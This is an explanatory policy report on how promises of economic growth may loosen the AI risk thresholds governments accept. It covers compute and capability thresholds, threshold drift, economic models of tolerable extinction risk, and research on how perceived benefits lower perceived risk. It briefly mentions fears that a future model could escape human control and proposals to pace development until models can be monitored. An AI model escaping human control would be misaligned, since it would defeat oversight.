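# How promises of economic growth affect the AI risks that governments accept

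## What is a risk threshold for AI, and in what ways can a government loosen one?

Governments promote artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of growth, meaning higher output and productivity, new jobs and new investment, and many have also begun to write rules for its dangers. The most serious dangers involve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. The same abilities could help a criminal attack a power grid or a terrorist make a biological weapon, and some researchers fear that a future model could escape human control.

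A government that lets companies build and sell AI models accepts some chance of harm, even if no official puts a figure on it. A growth promise, meaning a claim that AI will increase output, productivity, jobs or investment, gives the government a reason to accept more. Laws and regulations are better evidence than speeches of whether governments do accept more, since a minister can promise both prosperity and safety in one speech. But laws and regulations contain several kinds of limit, and writers on AI policy tend to call them all "thresholds".

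### Tolerance and thresholds

Risk is usually defined as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or government is willing to bear. A risk threshold is a level of risk above which somebody must act and below which people may accept the risk. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take this distinction between tolerance and threshold from the history of nuclear engineering. It matters for AI because every government has some risk tolerance, but few have written down a threshold.

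Written thresholds are common in older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of flight (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The British nuclear regulator has two thresholds. It treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries with two thresholds also require operators to keep reducing any risk that falls between them until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

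Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model with that kind of confidence, so companies and lawmakers mostly use stand-ins. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as finding serious software flaws unaided, that triggers extra duties. The developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety policies built on capability thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law covers a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 set one at 10^26. Training computation is only an indirect measure of risk, but a developer can count it and forecast it before training begins.

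### From a probability to a number of operations

An example with invented numbers shows how the limits connect. Most of its steps come from Koessler and colleagues: choose a risk threshold, build a risk model (a map of the pathways from an AI system to a harm), and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. The example adds a step that goes from ability to computation.

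Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most one in a million, or 10^-6, to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. That limit is lenient by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of 1,000 deaths ranged from 10^-6 for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 10^-11 for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

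Analysts then estimate that ten groups a year try to make such a weapon, that one group in ten would use the model, and that one finished weapon in a hundred would kill 1,000 people. Write u for the uplift, the increase in a group's chance of finishing the weapon that comes from the model's help. The yearly risk that the model adds is

10 × 0.1 × u × 0.01 = 0.01u

and to keep this at or below 10^-6, u must be no more than 10^-4, or one in 10,000.

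No test can measure an uplift that small, so evaluators would have to pick a task they can observe, perhaps guiding an untrained person through the hardest laboratory steps, and judge that any model able to do it would break the limit. That task becomes the capability threshold. Suppose the smallest training run to produce such a model took 10^26 FLOP. A legislator who wants some margin might require developers to run the test on any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which becomes the compute threshold.

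If the analysts are wrong by a factor of ten on each of their three estimates, the permitted uplift can change by a factor of 1,000. Using the Swiss figure instead of the British one lowers it to one in a billion. If the developer's safeguards keep out 99 of every 100 groups that would have used the model, the permitted uplift rises to one in a hundred, and a much more capable model meets the same risk threshold. A government can therefore relax a capability threshold for good reasons without becoming more tolerant of risk.

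The example counts only the risk that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this approach for dangers that existed before AI, provided that the increase is measured in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Should the risk threshold decide?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to start a large training run or release a model. The risk threshold should inform these choices without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve. Expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, such as redundancy, should count as well. A company could also compare a risk estimate directly with the risk threshold. An estimate above the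 threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to test the model further, but would not trigger an automatic ban.

Even if it decides nothing by itself, a risk threshold is useful, partly because it concerns deaths and damage directly. A capability threshold, used as a stand-in for risk, may target an ability that turns out to be harmless. A risk threshold also gives different dangers a common unit. A company that sets separate capability limits for cyberattacks and biology may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other, although Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates alone would reveal this. A threshold ties the estimate to a consequence, so a worrying figure cannot simply be ignored. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safety measures, though the regulator then needs the expertise to check their estimates.

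Once companies know how risky a model is, they have strong incentives to decide that this level of risk is acceptable. Setting a threshold beforehand prevents this, which is the argument for thresholds most relevant to growth. But Koessler and colleagues concede that a company that can't change its threshold may be tempted to underestimate the risk instead. They suggest using outside assessors, having regulators check the estimates, and dividing the work, so that one assessor judges only how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen and another judges only how much it helps them release it.

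The main objection to risk thresholds is that the estimates behind them are unreliable. There is little data on past AI incidents, and the outcomes that matter most are rare. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them. Because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, its developers cannot foresee every use or answer for it, so regulators would have to specify which effects count. Someone would also have to decide how much a human life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues reply persuasively that companies already make these judgements implicitly every time they release a model.

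Greater benefits can justify a higher, less strict risk threshold, and so can a greater cost of reducing the risk. Maritime regulators have calculated how much benefit is needed to offset one death, using company revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific advance may never show up in it. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the estimates look unreliable. That allowance seems sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also means a promise of growth can change what a company or regulator permits without changing the stated risk threshold.

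### Starr's limits for nuclear power

American nuclear experts had a similar argument more than forty years ago. In 1979 an advisory committee recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider numerical safety goals for reactors, and laboratories, manufacturers, universities and public interest groups sent in proposals.

One risk threshold came from Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the electricity industry's research institute and a pioneer of risk analysis. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed an upper bound of 10^-4 deaths per person per year, about equal to the everyday risks that people normally accept, and a stricter design target of 10^-8. He set the target well below the bound because engineers could only estimate a plant's risk and needed to leave room for error.

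The lower figure is stated inconsistently. Khlaaf and West quote it both as 10^-8 and as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10^-8 is 0.01 deaths per million, and 0.1 per million would be 10^-7. The mismatch comes from the abstract of Starr's paper, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, repeats it in a history of its safety goals. Starr very probably meant 10^-8. A year after his paper, Solomon and Nelson (1982) listed his goal as 10^-8 in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* and noted that it was 10,000 times lower than his upper limit, which would not be true of 10^-7. In a city of a million people, the upper limit would allow 100 deaths a year and the design target one death a century.

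Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed criteria and found little consensus. Limits on the yearly chance that a reactor core would melt ranged from 5 × 10^-7 to 4.5 × 10^-3, and criteria that differed by orders of magnitude could rest on equally plausible reasons. Solomon and Nelson thought a gap of a factor of 10,000 might mask any benefit of having a numerical criterion.

The regulator nevertheless proposed guidelines in 1982. One was that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people nearby already faced from other accidents. Another was that the chance of a large core melt should normally be below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The regulator added that the numbers should aid professional judgement, not replace it, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues now advise for AI. The choice of numbers was largely subjective, but once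 they existed, outsiders could compare a plant with them and see if a later government changed them.

### Reading tolerance from the rules

AI has nothing equivalent. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments declared that they intended to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards, and 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds, which they could define by capability. A year later, Khlaaf and West found that global governance efforts had still not agreed on a tolerance for AI risk, and they objected that AI companies had filled the gap, especially in military uses. The EU AI Act has rules for high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of a product. Developers must reduce the remaining risk of these systems to a level "judged to be acceptable", but the Act attaches no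 probability to that phrase.

Governments are silent about numerical limits largely because the risk is hard to estimate. A regulator who announced a limit of 10^-6 could not tell whether any given model met it. The silence is also partly due to disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. A government must choose one level for everybody, because a catastrophe would harm both people who welcomed AI and people who did not, many of them in other countries. There is probably a political reason too. A published limit would show voters what chance of mass death their government considers tolerable, and few ministers would want to defend that figure when announcing a new data centre.

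If a government hasn't stated its risk tolerance as a number, an observer has to infer it from the rules: which models and uses they cover, what developers must do, when the duties begin, and who checks. This inference can be wrong, because a regulator may relax a rule without becoming more tolerant of risk. It may have learned that a danger is smaller than it had feared, or that another safeguard already deals with it. This report therefore defines "loosening" narrowly, as any change that lets more risk through, whatever the motive.

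A hypothetical law covers every AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. From January 2027, the developer must test whether the model can help make biological weapons and send the results to a regulator before release, or pay a fine. A government can loosen such a law in seven ways.

1. A higher number: the legislature moves the line to 10^26 FLOP, and every model between the two figures drops out.
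2. Narrower scope: an amendment exempts models that the developer offers for free download.
3. A lighter duty: the developer may send a short summary in place of the test results.
4. A later date: January 2027 becomes January 2029.
5. Weaker enforcement: the regulator loses half of its inspectors, while the text of the law stays the same.
6. An outdated measure: the line remains at 10^25 FLOP, while developers learn to produce the dangerous ability with less computation.
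7. No limit at all: the government repeals the law, or never passes it. Biden's order is now defunct, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an analysis from a research group that tracks trends in AI.

A comparison of thresholds would show only the higher number. A cut in inspectors may appear only in a budget. Governments can also combine one change that loosens the rules with another that tightens them, such as a higher number with a stricter test. The net effect then depends on how dangerous the models that the higher number exempts are, and on how much the stricter test reduces the risk from those still covered.

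### Drift

A threshold can loosen because its measure becomes outdated, which is called drift. Unlike the other six ways of loosening a threshold, drift doesn't require anyone to make a decision. A compute threshold, for example, is a fixed number, but the abilities that a given amount of computation can produce keep changing.

In the biological example, the dangerous ability first appeared at 10^26 FLOP, and the law applied to models trained with at least 10^25. Suppose that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, the ability takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the law's threshold. After three years, it takes 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, so a company can train a model that would fail the government's test without having to run the test.

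The computation needed to train a model to a given ability is falling, though how fast is uncertain. The think tank CNAS, writing when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the point of comparison, projected that the cost of reaching any given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which does not reduce the number of operations, so the FLOP needed would fall more slowly. More direct evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described this as bad news for any agreement that depends on monitoring computation. A reply pointed out that the largest models may still have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".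 Even so, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed models at or near the frontier.

The computation count also covers less of what improves a model than it used to. When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90–99% of training computation went into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, according to Epoch AI. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training in reasoning, from synthetic data and from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. The rules often don't count the computation used for this work.

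A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models because training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI observes in a separate study of model counts that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

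These two effects do not cancel out, because they concern different models. As training runs grow, more large models cross the threshold, many of them quite ordinary by then, while efficiency gains let small, capable models stay below it. A law can therefore burden more companies every year and miss more of the danger. Raising the threshold lets more risk through, since a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has not become any safer. But a regulator may raise it only to keep its workload steady, so the change is weak evidence that a promise of economic growth had any effect, unless officials gave growth as a reason or companies used it to argue for the change.

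One alternative is to set the threshold relative to the largest current training run. Kumar and Manning found that this would keep the number of covered models stable, at 14 to 16 a year. That keeps the workload manageable, but the threshold rises as the largest runs grow, so a model that is subject to duties one year may be exempt a few years later, even though its abilities have not changed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, and advises regulators to update the threshold and add other measures.

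Developers have begun to discuss such a measure. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a score for how well a model predicts and compresses text after the first stage of training. Each company would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Loss reflects gains from more efficient training methods, which a count of operations misses. However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone would probably drift too, as developers got more of their gains from that stage.

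## How much risk would faster growth justify?

A regulator who wants to weigh growth when choosing a risk threshold needs a way to compare percentage points of growth with chances of death. Economists have worked one out for the extreme case in which AI either makes everybody much richer or kills everybody. The best-known version is in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, asks how long a society should keep using an AI that raises both growth and the risk of extinction.

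### The break-even rule

Jones imagines a society that can switch on an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Each year also brings a probability δ of human extinction, so the chance of surviving the whole run is e^(−δT). To keep the algebra simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. Write u(c) for utility, the well-being a person gets from a year of consumption c, and count death as zero. The society should choose T to make this as large as possible:

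e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The full expression also includes the number of people and a discount rate for the future, but neither affects the best choice of T.

Running the AI a little longer raises consumption by a fraction g. That is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one extra dollar. It also brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). Carrying on makes sense as long as the cost is no greater than the gain:

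δ × u(c) ≤ g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

v ≤ g/δ, where v = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they judge safety rules. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 for each remaining year. Jones puts consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

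The break-even risk is therefore δ = g/v. If AI adds 2% a year to growth, the society should tolerate a yearly extinction risk of up to 0.33%, or one in 300. For 5% growth the limit is 0.83%, and for 10% it is 1.67%, or one in 60. These limits are very lenient. Even the lowest is 33 times the upper bound that Starr proposed for nuclear power, which did not concern extinction.

The limit on risk is proportional to g, so overstating growth fivefold raises the tolerated risk fivefold. Suppose officials expect 10% growth and accept a yearly risk of 1.67%, but growth turns out to be 2%. If v is 6, the risk from each year of use is as bad as permanently losing 10% of consumption, while the gain is only 2%.

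Growth that would have happened anyway should not count towards g. Jones's simple model assumes no growth once the AI is switched off, which overstates the benefit of using it. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that extends Jones's model, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. In one case this cut the best period of use from 37 years to 15, and in another it made not using the AI the best choice. The effect was modest where AI-driven growth was very fast.

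The value of v is also rough. In a later paper Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would lower v to about 4.5 and raise the limit for 10% growth to 2.2%.

### When to stop

With v at 6, the rule determines whether to start. When to stop depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer, which depends on risk aversion, a measure of how fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption grows. At a risk aversion of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Above 1, well-being has a ceiling. At a risk aversion of 2, for example, Jones's utility function is u = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's American level is 1. Well-being is then 6 today, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7.

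Jones considers an AI that brings 10% annual growth but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. In his model, society should stop using the AI once v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In this example v starts at 6, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
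|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, a society accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for about 55 times the consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, it accepts a 4% chance for a 57% gain. If the yearly risk (δ) is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) falls to 5. This is below the threshold of 6, so all three societies should stop at once, including the log-utility society, which would otherwise accept the risk for 40 years.

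Since v rises with consumption, a richer society should accept less risk for the same growth. Richer people lose more if they die, and a further rise in income benefits them less. At a risk aversion of 2, v equals 7c − 1, which is 2.5 for people with half of today's average American consumption, 6 for the average American and 13 for people with twice the average. For an AI that adds 10% growth, the break-even risks for these groups are 4%, 1.7% and 0.8%. Jones concludes that people in poor countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to take such gambles. Likewise, if a growth promise comes true and consumption doubles, the next promise of 10% growth justifies less than half as much yearly risk.

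### The exception for longer lives

The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. Jones shows this with a second model, in which society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces the whole extinction risk at the start. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and risk aversion is 2, society should accept a one-off risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. At a risk aversion of 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%.

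Immediate infinite consumption raises the limit far less, from 4.9% to only 7.1% at a risk aversion of 2. On this reasoning, a promise of cures should justify a government accepting much more risk than a promise of output would. But doubling the human lifespan is an enormous assumption, and a government that relied on it would also have to show that a safer, narrower system could not produce the cures.

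### Why tolerance can stay low however fast the growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a similar one-off choice and reach much stricter limits. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Their planner can keep humans in charge, with growth of 1.75% a year, or hand the economy to an AI that brings much faster growth but may have the wrong goals and kill everyone immediately. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of extinction under log utility. The limit falls to 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner think realistic (one passage misprints the figure as 0.0028%), and to about 0.001% at a risk aversion of 2.

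When risk aversion is above 1, faster growth justifies little additional risk. At a risk aversion of 1.5, raising AI-driven growth from 5% to 40% a year increases the tolerated risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%.

This is compatible with the break-even rule, in which five times the growth justifies five times the risk, because that rule concerns the risk of the next year of use. Growiec and Prettner calculate the total risk worth running for an entire future of growth. Jones's simple model also limits the total risk. At a risk aversion of 2, the total extinction risk worth accepting never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the values of g and δ, because faster growth brings society sooner to the level of consumption at which it should stop using AI. With a yearly risk of 1%, raising growth from 10% to 50% shortens the period of use from 4.5 years to 4 and slightly lowers the total risk. Under log utility,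 the total can reach 63%.

The models also value life differently. Jones picks utility functions that make a year of life worth 6 years of consumption today (v = 6) at every level of risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at bare subsistence. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which makes v about 11 under log utility, 430 at a risk aversion of 1.5 and 47,000 at 2. The last figure is hard to believe, since many people take dangerous jobs for modest extra pay. The smallest limits in *The Economics of p(doom)* therefore depend heavily on this choice of zero point. With Jones's values, the one-off limit at a risk aversion of 2 is 3.2% for growth of 5% and 7.1% for infinite growth. The two models' limits differ by orders of magnitude, but in both models the benefit of faster growth soon levels off.

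How fast the value of extra consumption levels off depends on risk aversion, so whether the coefficient of risk aversion is set at 1 or higher matters more than any growth forecast. Growiec and Prettner point out that most estimates from individual behaviour are above 1. Jones adds that log utility, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1, would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion he finds unappealing. Both arguments support the more cautious results, though how people save and insure themselves is weak evidence of how much risk humanity should accept.

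A growth promise has the most influence when officials judge one step at a time. A regulator might approve each new model because a year's growth seems worth a year's risk. Unless the regulator also raises v as people get richer and keeps a running total of the risk, it could keep approving models well past the point where Jones's society would have stopped.

### Delay

In Jones's rule, the society can do nothing about the risk except stop, but it might do better to wait until it knows more. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster seem less likely. The best policy in the model is to start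 with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and expand to others as confidence grows.

Faster growth can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. In the paper's example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, half the sectors using it would be unable to stop using it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison. When damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

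The risk that faster growth justifies therefore depends heavily on whether harm grows with capability. For frontier models it probably does, since a system that can do more research can also do more damage. Jones remarks that the futures with the largest gains seem the most likely to be dangerous. If doubling g also doubles δ, the ratio g/δ stays the same, and the promise of faster growth justifies no extra yearly risk. An official who raises the growth forecast without revising the risk estimate has probably made a mistake.

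Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* makes this point in a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology, which favors delay. If people can discover the harms only through use, they learn little during a pause. The Effective Altruism Forum post models a six-month pause that cuts the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.3% or lowers it by around 0.4%.

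### Paying for safety

A society could also spend some of its income on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and compares the danger with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in reduced economic activity to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

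How much a government should spend on reducing AI risk depends on how far the spending lowers that risk. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions are unchanged, the best amount is zero. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP, which is nearly $300 billion a year for the United States, in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

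If AI will make future lives richer and longer, there is more to lose from extinction, so a government that believes the promise of growth should also be willing to spend more on safety.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator that makes the risk as small as it can within two economic limits. Customers of a leading AI company may lose only a set amount of service, and no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late. This approach avoids setting an exchange rate between money and lives. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. At the start, the company uses 50% of its computing power for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

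If customers lost 11.5% of their services over that period, or about two months' worth, the computing power used for those services could go to safety research. Doing this, with more of the research early on, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Research on stronger models would keep its share of computing power, so none of them would be delayed. The risk figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as judgements, not estimates.

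Gan's method requires the regulator to state how much output it will give up. It does not test whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and 51% is more than nine times the highest total that Jones's simple model allows at a risk aversion of 2. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), limits the risk directly, at close to 1% a month, and lets development slow down to stay within the limit. One such policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe and deprives customers of 13% of their services over five years. Even this ceiling is loose by Jones's rule, because a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, and with v at 6, growth would have to exceed 70% a year to justify it.

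### The assumptions behind the numbers

Jones calls his two values for the yearly risk "completely made up". Survey estimates are a little better grounded, though they record opinions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of computer scientists see at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. To use such a figure in the rule, someone must decide how many years to spread it over. Over 20 years, 10% is about 0.5% a year, which growth of a little over 3% would justify. Over five years, it is 2.1% a year, which would require growth of nearly 13%. Two people who accept the same survey and growth forecast could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they choose different periods.

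Jones's 2025 spending figures exclude the value of people not yet born. Counting one future generation, equal in size to the present population, raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. In the 2024 rule, future people count on both sides, since they would lose their lives in an extinction but enjoy the growth otherwise. Caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable one-off risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

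The value of v comes from how people treat risks to their own lives, but extinction may be worse than the sum of those risks. Jones concedes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would find the first worse. One reason it may be worse, according to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, and extinction removes that possibility. Accounting for this would lower the tolerated risk.

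All these models also assume that a single measure, such as consumption or services, can capture what people want from the future. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that a goal expressed only as consumption, utility or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that advanced AI would be more dangerous in an economy whose goal is endless growth. If so, a government that pursues growth harder raises δ as well as g. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

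No single planner makes these decisions for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide, and the careers of such people suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Companies also bear only part of the harm they might cause, which in Acemoglu and Lensman's model leads them to adopt the technology too quickly. Competition can push them further. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that firms may race even when reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

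The gains and the risks may also fall on different people. Growth promises usually refer to a national total, but the g in Jones's rule is the growth in a person's own consumption. Suppose AI adds 10% a year to average consumption but only 2% to a warehouse worker's. If her v is also 6, her break-even risk is 0.33%, a fifth of that for someone with the average gain. If she is poorer than average, her v will be lower, and she might accept more risk for the same percentage gain. Someone whose consumption does not rise at all has no reason, under this rule, to accept any extra risk. Many people in countries without an AI industry could be in this position, though they would die in the same catastrophe and have no vote on the threshold.

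## Why would a promise of growth change what a regulator accepts?

Few regulators calculate a break-even risk before they write a rule, but a promise of growth can still influence them. It can make a technology look safer, so that they approve more of it without changing their risk threshold. It can also persuade them to accept more danger, either because they want the growth or because they fear a rival will get it. Better risk estimates would correct a false impression of safety, but would do little to change regulators' willingness to trade safety for growth.

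### Benefits and perceived risk

Chauncey Starr, who later proposed the limits for nuclear plants, looked for that willingness in accident statistics. In a 1969 paper he assumed that the risks society had put up with in the past were acceptable to it. He compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and the death rates from activities such as driving and flying with their estimated benefits. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, "real or imagined". People also seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Under the third-power rule, doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable, whereas under Jones's break-even rule, doubling growth only doubles the yearly risk worth taking. If imagined benefits count, a promise of growth can raise the risk people accept even if the growth never comes.

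The third-power rule depended heavily on how the data were analyzed. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks and about 6 for involuntary ones, though the second figure rested on only three data points. Doubling the benefit could therefore multiply the acceptable risk by 3.5 or by 64. For miners, the relationship became roughly a straight line once Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that miners would have earned for the same work without the danger. The benefits were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, based on how much national output might fall without it, but counting only the utilities' output gave about $100. Anyone who estimates the benefits of AI has to choose in the same way between counting only the revenue of AI companies and counting everything that might depend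 on them.

A deeper objection is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) therefore asked people directly, having 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that people accept whatever society tolerates. But they did consider higher risks acceptable when the benefits were greater, as Starr had found, although nobody has a reliable formula for this relationship.

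Surveys also found that people tend to rate beneficial technologies as less risky. This is odd because few societies would keep a technology that was both dangerous and useless, so among technologies in use, the riskier ones should, if anything, be more beneficial. In 1994, Alhakami and Slovic linked the pattern to whether people liked a technology. Those who did rated its benefits high and its risks low. But participants might have subtracted the benefit from the risk before answering.

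*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In one, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had as long as they liked. The correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, as one would expect if people in a hurry rely on a general feeling.

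In the other experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read only about high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit text on nuclear power promised a great contribution to "economic development and prosperity". It did not mention safety, yet students who read about high benefits tended to lower their ratings of the risk. But across all the texts, only half of the attempts changed the rating that the text was meant to change. When an attempt succeeded, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

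Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered the rated risk by an average of 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. Reading about low benefits made people rate the benefits lower but did not raise the rated risk. A growth promise might therefore make AI look safer, while a sceptical forecast might not make it look more dangerous. This is a guess, because nobody in the study read a promise followed by a rebuttal. Efendic and colleagues also caution that the results do not prove emotion causes the effect.

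Regulators have staff, test results and a duty to give reasons, so they may be less suggestible than students. But their estimates of the risk from frontier AI depend heavily on judgement. The earlier biological-weapons example multiplied three such estimates. An official who felt positive about AI and lowered each one by a fifth would almost halve the resulting risk estimate. The risk threshold would stay the same, and each of the three estimates would still look reasonable.

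### Persuading lawmakers

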